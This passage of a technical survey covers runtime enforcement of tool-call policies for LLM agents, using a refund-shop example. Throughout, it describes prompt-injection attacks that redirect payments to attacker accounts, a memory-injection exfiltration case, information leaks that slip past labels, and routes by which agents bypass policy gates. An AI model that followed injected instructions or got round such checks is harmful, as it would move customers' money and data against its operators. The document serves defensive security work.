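when { context.input.amount > 20000 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approval_id: context.input.approval_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

If a supervisor approves $300 and the agent then changes the amount to $500, no recorded approval matches the call. The shop should add the remaining arguments to the list in the same way. A second policy can forbid the call if more than one refund request has used the same approval number. It counts requests instead of completed refunds, so parallel calls cannot get past it.

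*Agenra* also ties an approval to one exact call and uses it up before the tool runs. In its example, a reviewer approves sending a summary, and the monitor rejects an edited summary and even an identical one that the agent has produced again. Sankar and colleagues go further and tie a customer's confirmation to a version number for the relevant records. For a refund, this would catch a case where the call is unchanged but a clerk has refunded half the order since the supervisor approved it.

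None of these checks shows that two people took part. AWS says its `count` expression counts events, not different people. The agent also makes the `request_approval` call itself, so the log lists the same caller whoever approved the refund. The approval tool therefore has to make the supervisor log in, compare that identity with the requester's and refuse if they match. The tool compares accounts, so it would miss a clerk with two logins, and it also wouldn't stop a supervisor from approving everything.

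### Agent-C

Agent-C, the system mentioned earlier that uses constrained decoding to enforce the order of calls, can intervene before the model has finished writing a call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give it a small language with words such as `before`, `after`, `forall` and `exists`. In that style, a rule for the shop could be:

```
before(
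  issue_refund(order_id=order_id), True,
  f: verify_identity(email=.*),
  output(f) != "Error: not verified" &&
  state(order_owner(order_id)) == output(f)
)
```

Before any refund, the agent must have made a call *f* to `verify_identity`. That call must have succeeded, and the customer number it returned must match the order's owner. `state` looks up a fact in the shop's records, so this rule covers both R8 and R5.

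Agent-C translates its rules into first-order logic. This one amounts to:

Every step that refunds an order must come after an identity check that returned that order's owner without an error.

As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C repeats these steps:

1. It reads the text so far as a proposed tool call, which may be incomplete.
2. It looks up any records that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the history and has an SMT solver check whether the rules can still hold.
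4. If they cannot, it discards the offending text and samples again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
5. It continues until the call obeys the rules or it reaches a limit on retries.

Suppose the history contains only `get_order` and the model starts to write `issue_refund`. No earlier identity check can serve as *j*, so the solver finds that the rule cannot hold. Agent-C then backtracks, and the model may write `verify_identity` instead. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can redo a single argument or tool name. Commercial vendors do not reveal the probability of every possible next token, so Agent-C has to resample the whole call when using their models.

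Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test TACIT. Conformance measures how well the agent followed the rules on tool use, and utility is the share of tasks it completed without breaking them:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
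| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models started much lower, averaging 38% conformance. Two other guardrail systems, DynaGuard and AgentSpec, raised the average to 74% and 82%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%. Agent-C also prevented every harmful action in tests with malicious users.

The higher utility shows that strict enforcement need not prevent an agent from finishing its work. But part of the gain may come from how utility is defined. Tasks completed by breaking a rule do not count, so an agent that completes the same tasks within the rules scores higher without completing more of them.

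### What 100% leaves out

Agent-C's conformance score is perfect by design, because it does not run calls that break its rules. The score does not cover anything the rules leave out, and Kamath and colleagues' own examples show how easily such gaps occur.

The benchmark's written policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Their formal version accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so a refund could go to somebody else's gift card unless the refund tool rejects it. Sankar and colleagues use an almost identical attack as their example, in which a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Their runtime blocks the call partly because the card is not on the customer's account.

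Formal rules can also be too strict. The written policy lets an agent identify a customer by email or by name and postal code. The sample rule for viewing an order accepts only the email lookup, so by itself it would block customers identified by name and postal code.

### LeanGuard

LeanGuard, a runtime by Sankar and colleagues, checks calls against policies written as programs in Lean, the language that Cedar's developers used for their proofs. A rule can require that something happened at the previous relevant event, happened at least once before, or has held continuously since an earlier event. If a fact is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call. This avoids a problem in Cedar, which skips a prohibition if evaluating it produces an error. A computer-checked proof shows that LeanGuard's checker allows a call exactly when the event history satisfies a separate definition of the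 policy in temporal logic.

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, in 583 lines of Lean. They then tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters:

| Average of five models | No guard | Denial without a reason | Denial with the broken rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

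Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules and changed data, and with it they executed none. A language model judge compared each run with the benchmark's full written policy, only part of which the formal rules cover, and still found violations in 5.6% or 6.5% of guarded runs. The judge makes mistakes and graded some of its own runs, so these figures are only a rough estimate of what the rules missed.

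LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 411 came at the wrong point in the sequence, mostly because the agent acted before it had authenticated the customer or looked up the record. Two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy accounted for 164 of those 411.

On DTap, a collection of prompt injection attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had allowed the agents only to read data, so tasks that required a change could not succeed. In the telecom domain, where legitimate tasks required no changes, the completion rate stayed the same. Read-only access makes an agent hard to exploit, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks such as issuing refunds.

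LeanGuard can also search for a permitted call close to one it has denied. In one example, an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget, so a request for 70 becomes a request for 40. In 252 recorded denials caused by argument values, the search found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Under R7, a customer with $800 in refunds who asked for $400 would be offered $200. That obeys the policy but may not be what the customer wants. LeanGuard lets the developer define which changes preserve the user's intention. It does not yet run the search on live calls.

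### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* treats some permissions as things that an agent uses up, so giving the agent more permission can easily break a legitimate task.

Its example is a task that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The monitor searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first one that fits:

| | First permission | Second permission |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Delete B once | Delete A once |
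| Revised policy | Delete A or B once | Delete A once |

Under the original policy, an agent can delete A and then B, but it can't delete A twice. The revised policy has one permission that covers either A or B and a second that covers only A. Deleting A uses the first permission, so the monitor then blocks the deletion of B but allows a second deletion of A. A monitor that could reassign earlier calls to different permissions would allow the legitimate task of deleting A and then B, but it would still allow the agent to delete A twice.

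A developer who tested only the deletion of B would see no problem. *Agenra* therefore checks revisions with a method called simulation, which searches for a relation between the states of the old policy and those of the new one that covers the starting states. If *s* is related to *t* and a call *c* takes the old policy from *s* to *s*′, the new policy must also allow *c* in *t* and move to a state *t*′ related to *s*′. If such a relation exists, every sequence of calls that worked before still works, whatever its length. In the example, deleting A leaves the old policy with a permission for B and the new one with a permission for A. Deleting B then succeeds under the old policy and fails under the new one, so no such relation exists.

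The researchers tested the method on 51 policy revisions they had written. It certified all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers ran each broken task to confirm that it failed. The method also certified a real change in which an open-source application doubled its agent's message quota. Because the researchers chose the 51 revisions, the results do not show how often the method would certify a harmless revision in ordinary use.

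A certified revision can still be unsafe. In another example, an agent is allowed to email a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every existing task but also permits a second approved email. Similarly, raising the shop's R7 limit from $1,000 to $5,000 would break no refund that worked before, but whether customers should be able to receive that much is a separate decision.

The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. A shop whose agents work in parallel would have to queue their calls or use a lock like the one for R7.

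### Where to keep the history

All these rules require a record that lasts longer than a single request. MCP dropped its own sessions in July 2026, so a server cannot rely on the protocol to show which requests belong together.

AWS keeps the record in its policy engine. The application creates a session ID and sends it in a header with every request. If the engine has temporal policies, the gateway rejects any request without an ID. A new ID starts an empty history, so AWS warns that a caller who controls the ID can get around limits on the number of calls. AWS also says its service cannot enforce limits across sessions.

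This is a serious problem for R7, whose total has to outlast a conversation. The shop could use one ID per customer instead of one per conversation, and AWS's maximum window is 24 hours, which is what R7 needs. But when the shop adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends all open sessions on that engine, and the next ones start with no history. A customer who had reached the limit at noon could start again from zero after a policy update at one o'clock. An ID per customer would also let yesterday's identity check count today, unless R8 had a shorter window.

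The shop would do better to keep each kind of record where it lasts as long as its rule needs:

| Rule | Record | Organized by | Keep until |
|---|---|---|---|
| R6 | Refund deadline | Order | The deadline passes |
| R7 | Refunds and reservations | Customer | 24 hours have passed |
| R8 | Successful identity check | Conversation | The conversation ends |
| R9 | Approval and the exact call it covers | Approval number | The approval expires |

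The record for R9 has to stay after the agent uses the approval, or a second call could use the approval again. The model should not be able to write to any of these records. It should not choose the conversation ID either, because it could then supply the ID of a conversation in which somebody else had passed the identity check.

An agent that passes work to other agents can split the history of calls. AgentCore uses a token to connect an agent's actions across AgentCore components, but if a request passes through the shop's own servers, those servers have to forward the token. The connection does not extend across AWS accounts or regions.

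Operators who run Dogwood themselves have more to build. InfoQ reports that AWS intends the open-source interpreter only for testing. Operators have to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep each customer organization's history separate. These histories contain sensitive data, such as account numbers and identity check results, so operators also have to decide when to delete them.

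## Rules about where a value came from

R10 requires the agent to take the destination of a refund from the order record. Suppose a session goes like this:

```
get_order("A-1042")  -> account 40817265
read_message(17)     -> "Please use my account, 40817265"
issue_refund("A-1042", 120, 0, "bank_transfer", "40817265")
```

The model may have copied the number from the record, which R10 allows, or from the message, which R10 forbids. The call and the history are the same in both cases, so checking R10 requires information about where the number came from.

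The money reaches the same account either way, so a shop that cares only about the payment could compare the number with the order record, as it does with the price for R4. This comparison doesn't help with R11, the rule against disclosing customer data, because a reply can paraphrase a customer's file without quoting it.

### Passing a reference instead of the number

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that can keep values out of the model's sight. The host, meaning the software between the model and the tools, stores a value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The refund would then look like this:

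```
get_order("A-1042")
  -> { item: "kettle", paid: 120, payment_method: #get_order_0.payment_method }

issue_refund("A-1042", 120, 0, "bank_transfer", #get_order_0.payment_method)
```

Before the tool runs, the host replaces the name with the stored value and looks up where that value came from. The shop can refuse any destination that is not such a reference, so an account number the model writes out itself never reaches the payment service. FIDES hides a value only when showing it would make the conversation less trustworthy or more confidential. For R10, the shop would have to hide every destination.

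The stored origin should include the order number as well as the tool. Otherwise, a customer with two orders could persuade the agent to refund one order to the other's payment method. AgentCap's rule that a payment's recipient must not come solely from untrusted text would not catch this, because both payment methods come from the shop's records.

R10 also assumes that the order record is reliable. If the agent had a tool for updating payment methods, a customer could have it save a new account in one conversation and receive a refund there in the next. FIDES guards against this by labeling whatever a tool writes according to the call's inputs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a similar reported attack. A user asked ChatGPT about a page, and the page made it store an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, and ChatGPT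 then sent the user's messages to the attacker inside the address of an image. In Dongol's model, a defense that trusts the loaded memory fails, while one that treats it like any other untrusted text succeeds.

### How labels combine

A label records who could have written a value and who may read it. When a program derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

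readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For two customers, A and B, the shop's labels might be:

| Value | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| A's file | Shop | A, staff |
| B's file | Shop | B, staff |
| A's message | A | A, staff |
| Reply based on A's message and A's file | A, shop | A, staff |
| Summary of both files | Shop | Staff |

The host can then enforce R11 by allowing a message *d* to go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). It can send the summary to staff but not to A, and it can check this without interpreting the text.

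The host can't determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. If the agent opens B's file once, the host will block every later message to A in that conversation, including "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday."

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names two rules for tool calls that use such labels. "Trusted action" allows a call if the model decided on it without reading untrusted text. "Permitted flow" allows a message if every recipient may read its contents. For tools that send data out, the paper's system accepts a call that meets either rule, so a user can deliberately share a private file with someone new. Accepting either rule is too loose for R11, because an agent that confused customers A and B without reading untrusted text could send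 B's data to A and still satisfy "trusted action". The shop should therefore always require "permitted flow".

### Acting on a message without reading it

"Trusted action" causes the opposite problem for refunds. The customer's message is untrusted, so an agent that has read it can no longer make any payments.

FIDES offers a way around this with a quarantined model, a second model that has no tools:

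1. The host stores the customer's message in a variable.
2. The main model, which has not seen the message, asks the quarantined model whether the customer wants a refund, an exchange or something else.
3. Constrained decoding forces the quarantined model to choose one of these options.
4. The main model reads only the chosen option and decides what to do.

A hostile message can produce the wrong choice, but it can't pass an account number or an instruction to the main model. FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer and reject untrusted free text. A plan with many such questions still lets more information through. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

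### Fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a quarantined model but decides on all the steps in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the design. A privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a clerk who asks for a refund on A-1042 and a note of the complaint, it might write:

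```python
order = get_order("A-1042")
complaint = quarantined_model("Summarize the complaint", read_message(17))
issue_refund(order.id, order.paid, 0, order.method, order.destination)
save_note(order.id, complaint)
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. An instruction hidden in message 17 can change the text of `complaint`, but it can't add a call or replace the destination. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are Python functions that inspect the tags. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike the order handles, they describe data and don't grant access to a resource.

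The drawback, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do everything on this to-do list". An agent using FIDES can open the list and continue, but the conversation then counts as untrusted and the host blocks any later action that requires trust.

### Leaks through decisions

Tags follow data when it is copied, but a secret can also influence a decision without being copied, as in the earlier store-credit example. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow.

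Dongol proves that tags like CaMeL's can miss a leak when private data determines which public value a program sends. In the example, the quarantined model answers a question using the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The program then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the tag check. But an instruction in the email can make the answer depend on the notes, which lets the attacker learn one fact about them.

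FIDES has the same limit. It guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two databases contain the same public data but different secrets, their public data will still match after the same sequence of tool calls runs on each. The guarantee covers what each sequence writes, but not the agent's choice of one sequence over another.

A stronger property, noninterference, would require everything an attacker sees to be independent of the secrets. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would in effect bar an agent that had read anything secret from using any tool with public effects. In another example from Dongol, an agent writes a reply from private notes and an incoming email, so its host tags every reply as private and refuses to send it. Dongol proved this agent secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the strict rule means it never answers anyone. It also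 becomes insecure if outsiders can see the refused replies, so a shop should keep the arguments of blocked calls out of its error messages.

CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them. It is designed to close the leak in the 1-or-0 example, but Dongol leaves checking whether it does to future work. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper, described earlier, prevents this kind of leak.

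Dongol proposes a more lenient standard, called relative security. It compares the agent with a copy that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions, and counts only the leaks that the copy doesn't have. A calendar assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who asks for a meeting would pass. The standard suits prompt injection, but it doesn't suit R11 because it accepts any disclosure that the plan itself makes.

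### Results on AgentDojo

In 2025 Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These are the shares of tasks completed without attacks:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

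A manual review found 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and none on either agent with checks. Hidden variables recovered some, but not all, of the work that the checks had blocked. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to stop.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarizes CaMeL's original results as much better security than simpler defenses at a fairly modest cost in completed tasks. Two later papers reran it with newer models. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, used Qwen3-max, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested FIDES as well:

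| Test | Defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| | CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | None | 85.3% | 9.6% |
| | CaMeL | 75.3% | 1.5% |
| | FIDES | 56.9% | 0.4% |

CaMeL reduced performance by 10 to 23 percentage points, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the model and setup. Both papers also presented rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

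Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, argue that such comparisons are unfair to these defenses because, in practice, a company would make an undefended agent ask a person before every consequential action. When they counted only tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and their new system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

Prudentia gives the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which makes the document trusted. For an email with ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of giving ten approvals. But the user has to notice any hidden instruction before endorsing the email. In the shop, a clerk would have to make that decision because the customer wrote the message.

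### ToolFence

CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans. ToolFence leaves the agent alone and limits the arguments that decide who or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For a refund, an entry might be:

```
issue_refund
  order_id:     exact value in the request
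  amount:       get_order, field "paid"
  destination:  get_order, field "payment_method"
  uses:         1
```

Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note, can be left unrestricted. Ordinary software then checks each call against the list. If the list assigns a value to `get_order`, that value must appear in what the tool returned during the session, and the check fails if the tool has not run. The check compares values but does not trace where the model got them. In the opening example, it would accept an account number copied from the message if it matched the one `get_order` returned, and the refund would still go to the right account.

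If the agent needs a call that the list omits, another isolated model decides whether to add it. That model sees which sources the arguments must come from but not the arguments' values. When Li and colleagues removed this step in a test with Llama 3.3, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. When they instead removed the checks on arguments, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Restricting only which tools the agent could call therefore gave much weaker protection than also restricting the arguments.

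On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. When there were no attacks, it completed 64.3% of tasks, 2 points fewer than an undefended agent. It took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records so that each step looks like part of the job. It reduced the attack success rate there from 76.3% to 29.4%.

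### TraceGrant

TraceGrant also has a model write limits before the agent reads outside text, but its limits cover the whole task. It calls them a contract, which has four parts:

| Part | Example for a refund |
|---|---|
| MAY | Call `issue_refund` once, for this order |
| MUST | Look up the order, then pay |
| BIND | Take the destination from the order's payment method |
| VERIFY | The payment succeeded with exactly these arguments |

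Ordinary software checks that the contract is consistent and then enforces it. A tool result counts as evidence for an argument only if it came from the expected tool and query and has the right type. If evidence is missing, the software tells the agent what to look up. If there are several records to choose from, the software applies a fixed rule, and the call fails unless exactly one record fits. After the payment, the software compares what happened with what it authorized, and the agent can't report success until every required step is complete.

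None of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo or the 400 on ASB succeeded. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.3% for an undefended agent, and took about a third longer.

The zero attack success rate is weaker evidence for the runtime checks than it appears, because only 0.76% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded when Liao and colleagues switched those checks off. The model could still read the contract, which may have been enough to keep it on task. In a more direct test, the checker rejected all 82 forbidden calls it received, including calls with values from the wrong source. With the runtime checks off, the rejection rate was 11.4%.

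### Mistakes in the limits

ToolFence and TraceGrant both rely on a model to turn a request into limits. If the model makes a mistake, the software will enforce the wrong limits.

Liao and colleagues compared 97 contracts written by a model with contracts that people had prepared for the same tasks. Of the model's contracts, 86 showed no material difference, six were equivalent, five were stricter and none was looser. But when attackers who knew how TraceGrant worked tried 100 high-risk cases, two attacks succeeded.

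In one case, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The contract controlled which payment could change and by how much, but not the recipient, which was an optional argument. An attacker who had altered the notice redirected the rent. Either the human-written contracts had the same gap, or the model wrote a looser contract this time. Software can prevent this by rejecting any contract that leaves such an argument without a source, even if the argument is optional, as Liao and colleagues recommend.

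The other attack required no mistake in the contract. The user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number. TraceGrant correctly confirmed that the number came from the bill. Provenance can't show that a source is accurate, so before a payment to a new account, the system must also compare the number with a second source or a person must confirm it.

ToolFence failed when the user's request contained the false information. In a test of 285 unauthorized calls, it accepted five, all from one task in which the user gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

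That failure would be routine in the refund shop if the system treated customers as its trusted users. As with Progent, the shop should therefore write the rule for `destination` itself instead of having a model derive it from the request. This is easy for one refund tool with a fixed policy, but a general assistant has to derive its limits from each new request. Software can check that every important argument has a source, but not that the model chose the right source.

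## Putting the check on every path to the tool

A check on refunds protects the shop only if every refund passes through it. The test system in *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agents' security controls, normally requires a signed permit before a protected action can run. When the researchers deliberately opened a direct route to the action, it ran without a permit, although every part of the permit system still worked correctly.

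Complete mediation is the principle that every access must pass a policy check. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975, and security engineers call a check that meets it a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three classical properties of a reference monitor and applies them to its own system, a proxy between an agent and its MCP tools:

1. Every call goes through the proxy.
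2. The agent cannot change the proxy or its rules, because the proxy runs in a separate process.
3. People can analyze and test the proxy, because each of its four layers follows fixed rules.

The first property depends on how the operator sets up the system. If the agent can connect to the tool server directly, the proxy provides no protection, even if its code is correct.

An agent can often produce the same effect by several routes. *Metis* (2026) lists a built-in file tool, a shell command, a plugin, an alias and an MCP service as ways to do one thing. The shop's agent might bypass `issue_refund` and reach the payment provider through the provider's website in a browser, or with a direct request from a shell. Santos-Grueiro therefore pairs each kind of side effect with a list of bypasses that must fail, and makes no security claim for any route outside the gate.

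### Where to put the check

The shop can place its enforcement point inside the refund tool, in the agent framework, in a gateway between the two, or in an operating-system monitor.

| Placement | Information available | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool | Final arguments and the shop's records, but usually not the conversation | Another tool or credential that can move the same money |
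| Agent framework | The conversation, earlier calls and the sources of values | A shell, a browser, or an agent built with another framework |
| Gateway | Arguments and login details from every agent that connects | Local tools, and direct connections to the tool server |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs and connections, whichever tool used them | Activity on other machines, such as a vendor's servers |

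The refund tool is a good place to enforce most of the shop's rules because it has the order records and runs last. It can't enforce R10 as written unless the framework passes it information about where the destination came from. A gateway such as AgentCore's can apply one policy to many agents, but it needs the same information to enforce R10.

Controlling credentials can close many of the other routes. If only the refund tool holds the payment provider's key, an agent with a shell can write a payment request but can't authenticate it. A second key in a settings file would remove this protection. Stripe, a payment company, lets businesses tag a key as belonging to an agent, and Stripe's *API keys* explains that approval rules then apply to it automatically. Those rules don't automatically apply if the agent finds and uses an ordinary key. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* announces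 that from December 2026 its MCP server will accept only agent keys or an OAuth login, but a program could still use an ordinary key outside that server.

Framework controls often cover less than their names suggest. LangChain's rules on which files an agent may read or write apply only to its built-in file tools, not to custom tools, MCP tools or shell commands. They also allow any operation that no rule matches. Docker describes its agent's "restricted" mode as extra protection rather than a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

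LeanGuard denies any call whose effect it can't determine, such as a general shell command, and Sankar and colleagues recorded thousands of denials for this reason. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system, so it can block one harmful action inside a tool and let the rest finish. However, a language model decides the cases its fixed rules don't cover. The model can extend a permission from one file to a whole folder, so one mistake may expose many files.

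A monitor this low in the system also lacks context. *Kairos* (2026), which monitors all of a host's input and output, notes that such a monitor can only approximate where data came from. A $120 refund and a $900 refund may both appear to the operating system as encrypted connections to the same address, so the shop would still need the refund tool's own check.

### What three frameworks check by default

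For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), David Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public code of three popular projects, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, to see what each does after a model proposes a tool call. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the call's argument values against an authorization policy before running the tool.

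LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the shape of the arguments, and run it. LlamaIndex also looks up the name and passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and relies on the permissions of the business's key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and payment the model supplied. In a demonstration on LangChain with a simulated payment system, a call redirected a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account.

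The paper calls these lists of tools "capability gates", but a tool name on a list is not a capability in the way an order handle is, because it doesn't limit which order or account the tool affects.

The finding concerns defaults, and a developer can add the missing check. The check matters more with cheaper models, which businesses are likely to choose for high-volume work. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted unauthorized calls in 60.3% of attacks on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 leading ones. These were attempts in a sandbox, so they don't measure how often real businesses lose money.

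*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, using different methods. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still described framework defaults this way in November, but it cited the June audit without repeating it.

### ScopeGate

The audit also presents ScopeGate, a small program that checks each proposed call in five stages:

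| Stage | Condition for a refund |
|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists `issue_refund` |
| Authorization | Restricted arguments, such as the destination, have approved values |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero to the limit |
| Idempotency | The shop's software has supplied a key that identifies repeats of the same refund |
| Default deny | Every earlier stage passed without an error |

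The shop could use the second stage for R5 by loading the current customer's order numbers at the start of each session. The third stage covers R1 except that it accepts a refund of zero. ScopeGate checks each argument separately and keeps no running total, so it can't enforce R3 or R7.

No part of a ScopeGate policy may come from a model's output, even if people prepare the policy in advance. This excludes designs such as Progent and TraceGrant, in which a model writes the limits. It also means somebody has to maintain every list of approved values.

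ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set, which included altered names, wrong types and unusual amounts. In another test, an attacking model read each refusal and tried again. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized attempts, and all failed. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also blocked all 10 unauthorized payouts attempted by Latam-GPT, a Latin American model. It allowed all 10 harmless calls by two other models.

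These tests are too small to estimate how often ScopeGate would fail. It wrongly refused none of the 10 harmless calls, but even if those calls were a random sample of ordinary work, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The same researcher wrote both the control and the prepared attacks.

The prepared set did find a serious bug in an earlier ScopeGate prototype. Computers have a special numeric value called "not a number", or NaN, for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number returns false:

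```python
# lets NaN through
if amount > ceiling:
    deny()

# blocks NaN
if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling):
    deny()
```

The first version accepts the amount because no condition for refusal is met. The second accepts an amount only if a check confirms that it is acceptable. Standard JSON has no NaN, but some parsers accept it, including Python's default one.

### What has changed since the audit

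Documentation from late 2026 shows more options for human review, but the main finding still holds for LangChain and LlamaIndex. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a component that pauses chosen tools until a person approves, edits or rejects the call. Developers still have to switch this component on. They can also set a condition on the arguments, for example to pause only refunds above $200, an option LangChain had already released when the audit appeared.

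LangChain runs the test again after the reviewer answers. If the test no longer requires a review, LangChain ignores the answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose the shop requires a review of refunds to customers under investigation for fraud. If a supervisor rejects a refund but the investigation closes before the agent resumes, the refund goes out anyway. The test should therefore depend only on the call itself. A test for `amount > 200` also has ScopeGate's bug, since a NaN amount would skip the review.

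In LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, each tool's developer writes the confirmation step inside the tool. The sample tool waits for a reply from a user named Laurie, but the sample program copies that name from the request into the reply. The matching name therefore doesn't meet R9's requirement to show who answered.

Stripe has the strongest defaults of the three. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, trying to create a refund or payout with an agent key returns an error, and Stripe sends the request to a reviewer. The rule applies to the key, so an agent can't avoid it by switching to another program. Businesses can change or delete these rules, and the reviewer still has to judge whether the refund is allowed. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, so it can't show whether this protection is new.

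A pause for approval may not stop the agent's other actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause before an action, and in all five, another action from the same step could run during the pause. For example, an agent might email a customer that a refund is on its way before a supervisor has approved or rejected it.

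Actions escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models and unmodified frameworks. On ordinary customer-service tasks, models made changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. Khan's gate, which sits outside the framework, stopped every violation in the tests, provided that every action went through it. It added about a millisecond per change.

### When the call that runs is not the call that passed

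Even if every call goes through the check, the check and the tool can parse the same call differently. If a JSON object contains the same field twice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. A policy engine could then approve a $120 refund while the refund tool pays $900. The shop can avoid this by parsing the call once, rejecting duplicate fields, and giving the same parsed values to the policy engine and the tool.

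Rules that match text are as fragile for shell commands as for SQL queries. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, checks whether a command starts with a forbidden prefix. In its one failure in testing, a deny rule erred on the safe side by also blocking a similar command that should have gone to the user for approval.

Facts can change after approval even when the call stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an insurance example in which a case starts with three exceptions to the guidelines and has four by the time the agent tries to issue the policy. A check that confirms only that the call is valid and an approval exists would let the agent issue it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 66 tasks on this problem. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging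 the check with the action reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%. A payment service that checks the current record in the same step as the payment gives much stronger protection.

Retries raise a similar problem. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent handed the customer to a human. Blocking the retry was inconvenient, but a gate that accepted any retry would let an agent change the booking under an old confirmation.

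A tool's definition can also change after someone has reviewed it. Suppose the shop uses an outside payment server whose `amount` is in cents, and the server later switches to dollars. An agent that sends 12000 to refund $120 would then refund $12,000, even though neither the agent nor the shop's policy has changed.

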